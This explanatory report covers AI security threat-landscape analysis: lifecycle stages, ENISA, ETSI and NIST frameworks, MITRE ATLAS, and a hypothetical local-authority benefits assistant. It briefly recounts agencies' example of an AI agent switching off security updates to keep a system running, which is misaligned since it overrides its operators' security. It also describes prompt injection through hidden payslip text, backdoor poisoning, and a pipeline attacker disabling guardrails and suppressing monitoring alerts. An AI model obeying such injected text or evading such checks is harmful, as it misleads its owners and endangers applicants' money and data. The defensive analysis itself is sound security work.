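# Threat-landscape analysis across the AI lifecycle as a basis for AI security governance

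## What threat-landscape analysis is and what it is for

Threat-landscape analysis is a computer security method for working out what needs protecting in a system, or in a whole field of technology, and from what. For artificial intelligence, it helps an organisation or government decide which protections to require and at which point in an AI system's life. The timing matters because an AI system is vulnerable to different attacks at different stages. Someone who wants to corrupt what a model learns has to reach its data before or during training, so a filter on documents the finished model receives comes too late to undo the damage. Someone who wants to trick a finished model into giving away a confidential file can wait until it is in use, and checks on the training data will not stop them.

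Security agencies carry out the analysis for whole fields and publish the results, while companies and public bodies do it for the systems they run. An early official example for AI is *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, wrote with a working group of outside experts. It lists what needs protecting and what could go wrong at each stage of a machine-learning system's life. ENISA meant the list as a baseline for later risk assessments in particular sectors, for choosing proportionate protections, and for EU policy. It also wanted each item on the list to have an owner, so that somebody would be responsible for each protection. Lawmakers need owners identified too, because a legal duty has to fall on whoever holds the data, the model or the running system at the time.

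### The basic terms

ENISA took its account of risk from ISO 27005, an international standard for managing information security risks, and quotes it: "Threats abuse vulnerabilities of assets to generate harm for the organisation". ISO (2022) has since issued a new edition, which is still based on assets, threats and vulnerabilities, according to the American standards body ANSI.

An asset is anything of value that needs protection, such as training data, passwords or a business process like paying claims. A threat is a possible cause of harm to an asset, and a vulnerability is a weakness that lets a threat cause that harm. Risk is the harm expected when a threat exploits a vulnerability, judged by its likelihood and severity. A control is any technical or organisational measure that lowers a risk, such as encryption or a rule that two people must sign off a payment.

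The ISO sentence needs two adjustments before it fits AI. The word "abuse" suggests an attacker, but harm can also come from accidents, or from a system that does what its designers asked in a way they did not want. ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, gives an example in guidance written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. An AI agent (an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, with little or no human approval of each step) is told to keep a computer system running as much of the time as possible. It switches off security updates because they require restarts, which makes the system easier to attack even though no attacker was involved.

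The other difficulty is the phrase "for the organisation", because when an AI system wrongly refuses a claim or leaks a medical letter, most of the harm falls on someone outside the organisation. ENISA makes a similar point about EU data protection law, which ties the strength of security measures to the risk to people's rights and freedoms, so the asset to protect includes the free exercise of those rights as well as the stored record. ENISA adds that firms which weigh only their own expected losses tend to assume that incidents are unlikely, accept risks that are sometimes very high, and delay spending on security. This is a fairly strong reason for governments to require protections instead of leaving the choice to whoever runs the system.

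Security specialists also classify harm by whether it damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, mention a flaw in Microsoft 365's Copilot, an AI office assistant, that could have leaked data through the documents the assistant consulted. Integrity means that data and behaviour stay correct and that nobody changes them without permission. Smith and Ingram describe an image classifier that mistook a stop sign with a yellow square on it for a speed limit sign because researchers had doctored its training images. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. ASD's ACSC describes "sponge attacks", in which an attacker sends requests designed to use up computing power and memory so that none is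 left for other users.

The US standards institute NIST keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI with similar headings. In the OECD's summary, attackers aim to violate availability, integrity or privacy. But the vocabulary has not settled. In November, NIST (2026) released a new draft, open for comment until December 18, that focuses on agents and replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence".

### Landscapes, threat models and threat intelligence

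A threat landscape covers a whole field or sector. ENISA has published a general one for the European Union every year since 2013. In its methodology for these reports, ENISA (2025) describes a landscape as an analysis of past and current events that helps readers understand the threats they are likely to face, and lists policy making, risk management and training among its purposes. For each incident, the analysts ask which sector and assets it hit, how the attackers worked, what they probably wanted, and which measure would have countered them.

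Those answers are based on threat intelligence, which is collected and assessed evidence of what attackers are doing or can do. ENISA gathers it from published research, security companies, member states, social media and the websites where ransomware gangs (criminals who lock or steal data and demand money) name their victims. Gangs also use these lists to boast, so assessing the evidence is as much a part of the work as collecting it.

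A threat model is the same kind of analysis for one system. The people who write it know, or can find out, which data the system holds, which other programs it can control, and who can send it input.

A threat landscape is very different from a threat model, as a town council would find when reading the latest landscape. ENISA (2026) found that public administration was the most affected sector in the EU in 2025, with 31.8% of recorded incidents. *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the total as 8,257 incidents, so about 2,600 were in public administration. Of these, 81.8% were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic to make it unreachable and are often the work of political activists. That leaves fewer than 500 incidents of all other kinds across the public administration of 27 countries. Among the financially motivated incidents,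 36% were ransomware claims, and these mainly concerned municipalities. In one case, criminals attacked a single Swedish IT supplier and disrupted systems at about 200 municipalities and regional authorities.

The council can learn from this that criminals target public bodies like it, and that a supplier's weakness can become its own. It still needs a threat model to estimate how likely an attack on its new AI assistant is and how much one would cost.

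ENISA's 2020 AI threat landscape lists threats that could occur, whereas the agency's annual threat landscapes largely count incidents that have already happened. ENISA compiled the AI list from specifications, white papers and research literature, and did not cover particular uses of AI. It left likelihood and impact to later studies of individual sectors, so the number of threats listed does not indicate how large the danger is.

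### Securing AI, defending with AI, attacking with AI

"AI and cybersecurity" can mean at least three things, which ENISA distinguished in 2020. Cybersecurity for AI protects AI systems' data, their models and the computers they run on. AI in support of cybersecurity means that defenders use AI, for example to sort suspicious emails or search network traffic for intruders. Malicious use of AI means that attackers use it, for example to write convincing fraudulent messages or crack passwords. NIST later made the same distinctions in a draft guide for organisations, the Cyber AI Profile, under the headings "Secure", "Defend" and "Thwart".

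The analysis of threats to AI systems belongs under the first heading, though the headings overlap. ENISA put attacks on AI systems under both malicious use and cybersecurity for AI. Defensive tools also create overlap, because an AI tool that a company buys to guard its network is itself an AI system to secure. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, warns that generative AI can enlarge the attack surface (all the points at which someone could reach and affect a system) of an organisation that adopts it for defence.

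Attackers' own use of AI changes the threat to every computer system, including AI systems. GAO describes a case from February 2026 in which a person with little technical skill used several commercial AI services to carry out a widespread attack. The attacker reportedly got into several devices with passwords stolen in earlier incidents, because the devices had weak passwords and no second login check. AI seems to have helped the attacker exploit these familiar weaknesses at scale, so a threat model that rules out unskilled attackers because they could not manage a large attack needs revising.

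### How a language model is built and used

Most of the AI systems that current guidance addresses contain a language model, a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. The developer first collects a very large body of text from web pages, books, computer code and other sources. In pre-training, the developer runs this text through a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network predicts the next word or piece of a word, and the training procedure changes the weights to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. After many repetitions, the network writes fluently but is not yet very useful as an assistant. In fine-tuning, the developer continues the training on a smaller, more selective set of material, such as examples of good answers, ratings of the network's own answers, or documents from one profession.

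Programmers don't write an AI model's weights, and no one can inspect them line by line as they could ordinary software, so tampering during training is hard to find afterwards.

A developer can release the finished model by keeping the weights on its own servers and selling access, or by publishing the weights as a file for anyone to download, change and run. Once it has published the file, it cannot recall the copies. Downloading a model also carries risks. Smith and Ingram report that early in 2024 more than 100 malicious models turned up on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The files exploited a common storage format to run an attacker's code on the computer of anyone who opened them, and people were still finding new ones a year later.

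In use, a model can draw only on its weights and its input text. Organisations therefore add retrieval, in which ordinary software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and pastes them into the input. They may also add tools. To use one, the model writes a request in an agreed format, for instance to send a certain email to a certain address, and other software carries it out. ASD's ACSC uses "agent" to mean a model with tools, outside data, some memory of earlier steps and a way of planning. Each of these parts widens the attack surface.

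The attacks that most often come up in writing on AI security follow from this construction.

Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The attacker may change labels, marking harmful examples as harmless, or plant a trigger, such as a yellow square on a stop sign, so that the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Fine-tuning is as exposed to poisoning as pre-training. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can lead AI coding agents to run an attacker's commands on the victim's machine.

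Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages all reach the model as one stretch of text, and models do not reliably distinguish what they should obey from what they should only read. The attacker does not need an account on the system. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) defines the indirect form as one in which the instructions are in something the agent retrieves, such as a document, a support ticket or a web page.

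In weight theft, an attacker copies the file that contains a model's weights and so obtains the product of the whole training effort. Model extraction is slower but does not require a break-in. The attacker sends the model many questions and builds an imitation from the answers.

### A local authority's benefits assistant

A hypothetical example shows how these terms fit together. A local authority that pays benefits to residents on low incomes has too few caseworkers. To build an assistant, it downloads an openly published language model and fine-tunes it on past application forms, supporting papers and caseworkers' decisions. Applicants upload payslips, bank statements and tenancy agreements. The assistant reads these, retrieves the authority's eligibility rules, and emails the applicant if a document is missing. It approves small payments with no human review before the money is sent,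 which makes it an agent. It passes larger claims to a caseworker with a summary.

The company that trained and published the model is the provider, the organisation that develops and releases an AI system. The authority is the deployer, the organisation that uses it. But the authority also did part of a developer's work when it fine-tuned the model, and only the authority knows what went into the fine-tuning.

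The authority's assets include the benefits budget, applicants' files, the email account and its passwords, and residents' confidence that it decides claims fairly. Suppose an applicant hides white text on a payslip's white background, telling the assistant to treat the income as zero. The applicant is the threat, the budget is the asset, and the vulnerability is that the assistant may follow instructions in a payslip instead of treating it purely as evidence. A low payment limit is a control because it reduces the loss from each successful attempt, though it is less effective if a hundred applicants use the same trick.

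Poisoning could come from outside or inside the authority. The published model may already contain a hidden trigger when the authority downloads it, or somebody with access to the case archive may alter old decisions before the fine-tuning. Even without an attacker, if caseworkers used to wrongly refuse a certain group of applicants, the assistant will probably learn from the archive to refuse them too.

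Anyone can download the original model, but stealing the fine-tuned weights could expose information about the data used for fine-tuning. Smith and Ingram describe attacks that reconstruct pieces of a model's training data, in one case recognisable faces from a face recognition system, and others that establish only whether a particular record was in the training data. For most models, membership reveals little. Here every record is a benefits case, so showing that a person's record was in the set reveals that the person once applied for benefits.

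ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies describe a procurement agent, much like the benefits assistant, with broad access to an organisation's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's powers, and alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. The scenario is hypothetical, but from their analysis the agencies firmly advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. The benefits assistant handles bank statements and pays out public money, so an authority that took the advice literally would not deploy it. An authority that took it as a general aim might have a caseworker approve every payment, and would lose much of the time the assistant was meant to save.

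## Dividing the lifecycle into stages and mapping threats to them

The benefits assistant could go wrong when the authority downloads the model, when it fine-tunes the model on old cases, or when an applicant uploads a payslip. Analysts divide the life of an AI system into stages and examine each one in turn so that they don't overlook moments like these. Published divisions range from two stages to 32. The division matters because an analyst who treats two activities as one stage will probably look for only one set of attackers and one set of controls.

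### ENISA's twelve phases

ENISA's 2020 landscape is now dated, since it came out two years before ChatGPT and its examples are mostly systems that classify images or predict a number. Its method is still worth following step by step because later EU publications reuse its lists.

Analysts model threats to a system in five steps. They decide which security properties the system should have, map its parts and their connections, pick out the assets that need protection, and identify threats that could make those assets fail. Finally, they check whether the system is vulnerable to each threat, usually by looking at attacks that have worked before. ENISA did the first four steps and mostly left the fifth to later work, because vulnerabilities depend on how a particular organisation uses its system.

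ENISA described an AI lifecycle of twelve phases. An organisation first decides what question the model should answer (business goal definition). It then collects data (data ingestion), looks for patterns and gaps (data exploration), cleans, combines and labels the data (data pre-processing), and keeps the measurements that seem most informative (feature selection). Next it picks a type of model (model selection), trains it (model training), and adjusts the settings that the model does not learn in training (model tuning). An organisation with little data of its own can start from a model that somebody else has trained and train it further (transfer learning). After putting the model into use (model deployment), the organisation watches for changes in the world that make it less accurate (model maintenance). Finally, the organisation works out whether the system was worth building (business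 understanding).

Nine of the twelve phases come before anyone uses the system. The benefits authority would start at the ninth, transfer learning, although it would also have to collect, clean and label its own case archive.

ENISA sorted assets into six categories:

- Data includes raw, labelled and test data.
- Models include algorithms and the numbers that training sets.
- Actors are the people and firms involved, from data scientists to cloud providers.
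- Processes are activities such as labelling and training.
- Environment and tools covers software libraries, computing platforms and processors.
- Artefacts is a mixed category of documents and designs, such as data governance policies and the business case for the system.

ENISA noted the lifecycle phases in which each asset matters. Processors matter in every phase, whereas evaluation data, which developers use to check a model's predictions, matters only in tuning. ENISA also counted people as assets, so the table includes employees who might leak the training data or corrupt it by accident.

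To find threats, the analysts asked how each asset could fail. For example, an access control list, which records who may read or change a file, might let one group of sensors update a data set. If an administrator later adds that group to many other groups, it becomes hard to check which permissions each sensor has inherited, and an untrusted sensor may end up able to change the data. An attacker can also rearrange the groups deliberately to cause this.

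ENISA arrived at 74 threats in this way, under eight headings.

| Threat category | An example from ENISA's list |
|---|---|
| Nefarious activity or abuse | An attacker plants a pattern in training images, so that a surveillance system ignores an armed man whose T-shirt has the pattern on it |
| Eavesdropping, interception or hijacking | A thief copies data on its way into the system |
| Physical attacks | Someone damages the machines that host the model |
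| Unintentional damage | The data under-represents part of the population |
| Failures or malfunctions | Developers do not record why they chose the model's settings |
| Outages | A communications network goes down |
| Disasters | A flood or fire destroys the hardware |
| Legal | A supplier does not comply with data protection law |

Some threats appear under more than one heading because they can happen by accident or on purpose. Only about half of the entries fall under the first three headings, which mainly cover deliberate acts. ENISA even included dependence on a single supplier, while conceding that this is not necessarily a cybersecurity threat. Such a broad list makes it harder to overlook a threat, but it doesn't help an organisation with one security officer decide where to begin.

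### One complete row

ENISA spread the details of each threat over several annexes, one describing the assets, one describing the threats, and others placing both in the lifecycle. Joining the entries for labelled data gives a complete row:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Asset | Labelled data set (category: data) |
| What it is | Data items with informative labels, usually for training a model |
| Phase | Data pre-processing |
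| Threat | Manipulation of labelled data |
| Threat category | Nefarious activity or abuse |
| How it happens | Someone deletes enough labelled items, adds enough false ones, or changes enough labels |
| Consequence | The model learns to draw the line between classes in the wrong place |
| Property at stake | Integrity |

In the authority's case archive, the labels are the caseworkers' decisions. An employee who changed "refused" to "approved" on enough applications from people with large savings would teach the assistant to approve such applications. According to the row, the authority should therefore protect the archive before fine-tuning starts and check who has edited old decisions.

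The table is less reliable as a guide to consequences. ENISA lists the same threat again under unintentional damage, where it says the threat affects confidentiality as well as integrity, but it doesn't explain how a mistaken label could expose confidential information. A closely related entry, "label manipulation or weak labelling", appears under three headings with three different sets of affected properties: availability and integrity, availability alone, and confidentiality and integrity.

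ENISA also gave rules for deriving a threat's effect on ten further properties, such as safety and accountability, from its effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability. For example, a loss of integrity may reduce accountability because it becomes harder to establish who did what. On a literal reading of the rules, a loss of integrity alone can affect seven of the ten properties. Most of the deliberate threats in the table involve integrity, so the extra properties do little to distinguish one threat from another.

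### What the 2020 map left out

ENISA left likelihood and impact to later sector studies. It also assumed, in a footnote to its lifecycle, that the sources of data are already secure. It did not apply this assumption consistently, because its threat table includes data brokers who corrupt the data they supply, deliberately or by accident. An analyst who did apply it to a language model would exclude one of the main routes for poisoning, since much of the training text comes from web pages that strangers can edit.

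ENISA mentioned disposal in its general description of an AI system's lifecycle, but none of the twelve phases covers it. ENISA also discussed cloud services, communication networks and data-collecting sensors only briefly, and referred readers to its separate threat landscapes for those.

The landscape also predates language-model agents, though some of it carries over. The entry on backdoors in third-party models describes fairly well the risk the authority takes when it downloads a model. The closest entry to the white text on the payslip is "adversarial examples", which are inputs changed in ways people cannot see so that a model gives a wrong result. But an image classifier misled in this way produces a wrong label, while an agent that obeys a hidden instruction may send an email or pay out money. ENISA had no reason in 2020 to give such an agent's permissions their own phase.

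### ENISA's work since 2020

ENISA followed the landscape with a study of controls for machine-learning systems in 2021 and a broader framework, *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (Polemi and Praça, 2023). Polemi and Praça acknowledged that the two earlier studies did not cover the whole lifecycle from concept to decommissioning, the surrounding infrastructure or the full supply chain. They still kept the 2020 lifecycle, its six asset categories and its eight threat categories, and used them as the middle of the framework's three layers.

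The bottom layer of Polemi and Praça's framework is ordinary security for the computers and networks on which AI runs. The middle layer adds what is specific to AI, and the top layer adds what is specific to a sector such as energy or health. The order reflects advice that organisations should add AI security to their existing practices instead of starting afresh. Polemi and Praça cite a 2022 survey of 139 industrial practitioners that partly supports this advice. Most of the attacks they reported involved ordinary infrastructure, while only 2.1% of the practitioners reported inputs designed to fool a model and 1.4% reported poisoning. These figures date from before most organisations had a language model to attack, so they are weak evidence about the present.

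Polemi and Praça also counted social problems, such as bias and lack of fairness, as threats. Because these can change while a system is in use, they wanted organisations to repeat their risk assessments throughout the lifecycle. They surveyed the national authorities that would have to check such work and found their readiness low.

ENISA partly kept its promise of sector studies. According to the European Commission's *ENISA publications on AI and cybersecurity*, ENISA published two cases alongside the framework, one on diagnosis from medical images and one on forecasting electricity demand. Neither is much like a benefits office, but each considers a particular use of AI, which ENISA deliberately avoided doing in its 2020 landscape.

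The landscape had also called for a toolbox of concrete measures against each threat. Five years later, *On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI* (Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), an opinion by ENISA's own advisers, made similar recommendations. It recommended a practical guide to securing AI systems, a risk management toolbox, and a simple worksheet for small organisations that have no risk management. It also recommended a library of worked examples and a way to track changes over a system's lifecycle. The opinion does not bind ENISA, but it suggests that people found the existing lists hard to use.

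In 2026 ENISA wrote mostly about AI as a means of attack. Its July paper on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, deals mainly with how fast such models find flaws in software (ENISA, 2026). One organisation told the agency that it used to register about 80 flaws a quarter and was finding about 500 a day with frontier AI tools. The paper also includes a short warning about "inside-out" attacks, in which intruders arrive through a trusted update or a compromised software component and never have to break through the outer defences. The warning applies to AI systems as much as to any other software.

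The general landscape that followed in September has chapters on criminals, state-linked groups, information manipulation and politically motivated hackers, but none on threats to AI systems. In the summary, ENISA discusses AI as something that attackers use. The agency's message in November was much the same, judging by the headline of Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026). So ENISA has kept up with attackers, but its stage-by-stage map of what they might attack in an AI system is still essentially the one from 2020.

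### Where one stage should end and the next begin

ENISA's phases follow a data scientist's workflow, so developers recognise them easily, but adjacent tasks in a project plan can face quite different attackers. Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* that most published lifecycles have this problem, and propose drawing stage boundaries according to security instead.

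Their rule compares activities in three respects: who could attack, what the attacker could reach, and how. The last of these includes the privileges the attacker needs and the login or other check that stands in the way. If one of the three changes enough to alter the security concerns, a new stage begins. Activities that are similar in all three respects stay together. (Batzolis and colleagues call the things an attacker could reach "artifacts". They mean any exposed asset, including data and model files, whereas ENISA used the word for one category of documents and designs.)

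They distinguish four classes of attacker, and the benefits assistant could face all of them. External adversaries have no legitimate access and must work indirectly, for instance by planting text on web pages that the model's provider will collect. Insiders, such as a caseworker who can edit the archive, corrupt material where the organisation creates it. Supply-chain intermediaries, such as the website that hosts the model or the programmer who maintains a software library, control something before it reaches the authority. End users have legitimate access. An applicant who uploads a doctored payslip has a valid account and uses the form as intended, so the checks that keep outsiders away will not help. The authority has to examine what applicants send and restrict what the assistant can do in response.

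Batzolis and colleagues use the rule to divide the lifecycle into 32 stages in four layers. An asterisk marks the 13 stages that they say earlier frameworks do not clearly separate.

| Layer | Stages | An example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Data (6) | Sourcing; pre-processing; versioning; annotation\*; synthetic data\*; provenance and integrity\* | Someone falsifies the record of where data came from, to disguise poisoning |
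| Model (9) | Acquisition; pre-training; supervised fine-tuning; preference training\*; optimisation\*; evaluation; packaging; signing\*; red teaming\* (attacking a model to test it) | A model passes its tests but behaves differently after developers compress it |
| Distribution (5) | Registry; distribution; software dependencies; updates\*; bill of materials\* (a list of the model's components) | A malicious update arrives through a channel that installs updates automatically |
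| Application (12) | Serving; inference; orchestration; vector store (an index for retrieval); retrieval; monitoring; output filtering; feedback collection; multi-model systems\*; input validation\*; agent permissions\*; decommissioning\* | An access key for a retired system still works |

A larger share of the stages covers use than in ENISA's list, and the application layer alone has as many stages as ENISA's whole list has phases. This change is reasonable for systems that retrieve documents, remember conversations and operate other software, because these activities do not fit easily into a single "deployment" phase.

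### Fine-tuning and preference training

The clearest example of the rule is the boundary between supervised fine-tuning and preference training, which are combined in many lifecycles. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to respond in the same way. In preference training, people rank several of the model's answers. Developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these rankings, and then adjust the first model so that its answers score highly.

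Batzolis and colleagues separate supervised fine-tuning from preference training because the attackers, exposed assets and means of access differ, even though one team may carry out both in the same week. The people who put together the instructions and responses for supervised fine-tuning can poison it by slipping harmful instructions into the examples. In preference training, the people who rank answers or train the reward model can falsify rankings, or build a trigger into the reward model so that it gives high scores to bad answers under certain conditions.

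These stages need different checks. A developer can have someone read a sample of instruction–response pairs and look for bad advice. Reading the answers in a preference data set is not enough, because every answer may be harmless and the attack may consist only of which one the evaluator preferred. To find it, the developer could give the same comparisons to several evaluators and look for someone who consistently disagrees with the rest. Even a perfect set of rankings will not reveal a trigger in the reward model.

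It is less clear whether the benefits authority would need a new stage. It has done only supervised fine-tuning so far, on old applications and decisions. If it now showed caseworkers two draft summaries of each claim and trained the assistant on their choices, the exposed asset would change from the case archive to a log of choices. The possible insiders would still be the same caseworkers, logging in with the same passwords. The rule allows a new stage, since one changed respect can be enough, but the case for it is weaker than at a large developer, where separate teams or outside contractors might handle the two kinds of training. The boundaries between stages depend partly on how an organisation divides its work, so no general list can fix them in advance.

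The division into stages also depends on how large a change must be to justify a new stage. Serving (running the machinery that makes the model available) and inference (producing an answer to a request) have the same end users as possible attackers. Batzolis and colleagues separate them because an attacker targets configurations and computing capacity in serving, but requests and answers in inference. That seems sensible, but someone else could use the same reasoning to split retrieval into searching, ranking and pasting. Batzolis and colleagues describe their rule as "a guiding heuristic rather than a formal decision procedure". They add that they may have left some activities together because researchers have published too little about the threats to each, so their map also reflects which attacks have attracted research.

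### One pipeline, several safeguards

Besides the 32 stages, the model has twelve units for the operational machinery that runs alongside them. These include automated testing and release, experiment records, monitoring, and guardrails, which are filters and rules that block unwanted outputs. Other lifecycle models tend to group all of this into one step. Batzolis and colleagues explain why they separate it using the example of an attacker who takes over the build pipeline, the software that automatically assembles, tests and releases new versions.

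The attacker inserts a poisoned model into the release process. Evaluation should catch it, so the attacker alters the experiment records to show that the model passed. Guardrails might still block its strange outputs, so the attacker switches them off in the configuration. Monitoring would then alert the staff, so the attacker suppresses the alerts. One break-in has now affected four of the twelve units, and the system still looks normal from the outside.

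The scenario is hypothetical, but it shows how easily an auditor can greatly overestimate protection by just counting controls. Suppose evaluation, guardrails and monitoring each miss one bad model in ten. If they fail independently, one bad model in a thousand gets past all three. But if the same administrator password controls all three, anyone who steals it can get a bad model past them whenever they like.

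A longer list of units does not by itself prevent this mistake. Following one attacker from unit to unit revealed the problem, but an analyst could list all twelve units, assess each separately and never notice that they share a password. The finer division gives the analyst separate units through which to trace the attack. A single entry called "operations" would not show that the records, the guardrails and the alerts all depend on the same system.

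A similar difficulty arises with feedback, which runs backwards through the lifecycle. If the assistant pays an applicant because of hidden text, the archive gains a false example of an approved claim, and the next round of fine-tuning may train the assistant to approve similar claims. Batzolis and colleagues recognise this loop but divide it among feedback collection, data sourcing and an operational unit for human feedback, rather than giving it its own stage. An organisation that assigns those to three different people could easily leave the loop as a whole unmonitored.

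### Coarser divisions

Two widely used documents use far fewer stages. NIST's catalogue of attacks, AI 100-2, has only two, training and deployment. Knowing whether the attacker acts before or after training ends may be enough for sorting attacks. But the catalogue puts data labelling, fine-tuning and preference training in the same stage, as Batzolis and colleagues point out.

The European standards body ETSI sets baseline security requirements for AI systems in EN 304 223, which groups 13 principles into five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes new standard setting baseline cybersecurity requirements* dates the standard's announcement to 15 January 2026. According to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*, the standard was written with newer threats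 in mind than those in ENISA's landscape, including indirect prompt injection.

| Division | Stages | What the boundaries follow | Separate stage for preference training? | Separate stage for retirement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | 2 | Whether the attack comes during or after training | No | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | 5 | The order of an organisation's work | No | Yes |
| ENISA, 2020 | 12 | The steps of a machine-learning project | No | No |
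| Batzolis and colleagues | 32 | Changes in attacker, exposed asset or access | Yes | Yes |

More stages do not guarantee wider coverage. ETSI's five include the end of a system's life and ENISA's twelve do not. For the benefits authority this is a real difference, because a retired assistant could leave behind a working email password and a file of weights from which someone might extract applicants' details. (Batzolis and colleagues credit ENISA with covering everything from concept to decommissioning, which fits the stated aim of the 2023 framework much better than the phases of 2020.)

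Finer stages help show which organisation could have acted against a threat. The malicious model files that appeared on Hugging Face in 2024 did their damage somewhere between training and use, so an analyst with only two phases has to force them into one or the other. Batzolis and colleagues distinguish packaging, signing and registry, which lets the analyst ask more useful questions: whether the publisher chose a file format that can run hidden code, whether it signed the file so that a buyer could detect changes, and whether the website scanned uploads.

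### Is the extra detail worth it?

The full model has 53 units, made up of the 32 stages, the twelve operational units and nine categories of governance that connect the stages to laws and standards. Even if an analyst asked only who could attack each unit, what they could reach and how, the analysis would need 159 answers, compared with 15 for ETSI's phases. A large developer with a security department could probably complete the longer exercise and keep it up to date, but a local authority could not, and many of its answers would be "not applicable" or "ask the provider".

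Batzolis and colleagues accept that complexity is their model's most fundamental limitation and suggest adopting it gradually. Organisations would begin with the four layers and the points where responsibility passes between them, then add the 13 newly separated stages, and use the full set only once their security work is mature. Gradual adoption makes the model easier to start using but delays its benefit. An organisation that stops at four layers divides the lifecycle more coarsely than ETSI does, and its analysts would again analyse fine-tuning and preference training together.

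The paper also argues that anyone who skips a stage at least knows which risk they have accepted. This is true only if the organisation records why it skipped the stage. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the stage did not apply or there was no time for it.

The other reason for caution is that Batzolis and colleagues built their model by combining earlier frameworks and research, and they say they did not derive it from measurements. They present the Hugging Face case and two other kinds of attack as illustrations, not as validation. They also count inconsistently in places. When describing their method, they count six operational units that appear in at least two of their main sources, but in a later section they count seven. This discrepancy matters little for security, but it shows how much the boundaries depend on judgement.

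The coarser divisions are no better supported. Batzolis and colleagues compare several of them, and the NIST, ETSI and ENISA documents all rest on theory. Their comparison also includes an empirical study by Wang and colleagues, which covers 529 publicly registered software flaws across 13 stages but leaves out decommissioning. Batzolis and colleagues are planning a companion study that will map known security concerns to their own stages. That would show whether every known attack fits a stage, but not whether the detail helps anyone. To test that, researchers could give the same system to two teams, one with five phases and one with 32 stages, and compare how many serious threats each team found and how long it took.

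Until someone does this, the boundary rule looks more useful than the full list, because an organisation can apply it to its own system and stop when further splitting changes nothing. The benefits authority could start from ETSI's five phases and divide them only where its attackers, assets or means of access clearly differ. It would probably separate downloading the model from fine-tuning it, because the danger in downloading is a stranger's file, while the danger in fine-tuning comes from its own staff. It would also separate reading applicants' documents from approving payments, since it can never fully control what people upload but can decide how much money the assistant may send. It would keep retirement as a stage and make somebody responsible for cancelling the email password.

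## Catalogues of attacks on AI systems

A list of lifecycle stages shows the benefits authority where to look for attacks but doesn't describe the attacks themselves. Analysts therefore also use shared catalogues, which describe known attacks and give each one a name and usually a code. Analysts can check a catalogue for attacks they have forgotten, so they rely less on the ones they have read about. The common names also help organisations share information. If a bank warns of "document injection" and a hospital of "hidden-text manipulation", the authority can't easily tell whether it faces one problem or two. If both give the same code, it can look up the code and see that they mean the same attack.

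The best-known catalogues come from NIST, the US research organisation MITRE and the software security group OWASP. They list many of the same attacks but arrange them differently, which affects what an analyst notices.

### NIST AI 100-2: what the attacker wants

The current edition of NIST's catalogue is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It first separates predictive AI, which assigns labels or estimates numbers, from generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It then sorts attacks by goal: making the system unavailable, making it give wrong results, or extracting private information. Attacks on generative AI can have a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system.

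Vassilev and colleagues next classify attacks by what the attacker must control. For generative AI, this may be some of the training data, the model's weights, or a resource such as a web page that the model will read. Some attackers control none of these and can only query the model. They also record whether the attack happens during training or deployment, and how much the attacker knows. A "white-box" attacker knows everything about the system, including its weights, while a "black-box" attacker knows little or nothing and uses the same interface as everyone else. The authority's attackers fall between the two, because anyone can download the original model and practise on it before sending in a payslip.

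Backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023), NIST's term for planting a hidden trigger in a model, shows how the scheme works. The attacker normally has to control some training data, to plant the trigger, and a later input, to present it. A dishonest caseworker could add an odd phrase to old approved claims, but would also need an applicant to use the phrase. The authority could therefore interrupt the attack at the archive or at the application form. If the trigger was already in the published model, the authority's fine-tuning may not remove it. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training.

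The catalogue deliberately covers only attacks that exploit the way models learn from data, and leaves ordinary break-ins to older catalogues. It also excludes failures without an attacker, so it has no entry for an assistant that learned from old decisions to make unfair refusals. Even within this scope, Vassilev and colleagues don't aim to be exhaustive. By July 2024, one online archive held more than 11,000 papers on the subject from 2021 onwards.

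### MITRE ATLAS: the steps of an attack

MITRE's catalogue, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), follows an attack from beginning to end. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of the methods intruders use against computer networks. ATLAS consists of tactics, which are an attacker's immediate aims, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. In its July release, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics. An attacker might gather information about the target, gain initial access, run malicious code, move to neighbouring systems, steal data and finally do damage, though many attacks skip some of these steps.

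Fourteen of the 16 tactics in ATLAS correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, so a security team that already uses ATT&CK can learn ATLAS fairly quickly. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. In AI Attack Staging, the attacker prepares an attack for a particular model, for example by training a substitute model to practise on.

In the "AI supply chain rug pull" technique (AML.T0109), the attacker publishes a harmless AI component, waits until people rely on it, and then releases a malicious update. This works because organisations often examine a component more closely when they first consider it than when they update it. The entry links to techniques that might come before and after, such as inflating the component's reputation and compromising the victim's supply chain. Checking the model carefully on the day of download therefore isn't enough to protect the authority if its software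 later installs updates unexamined.

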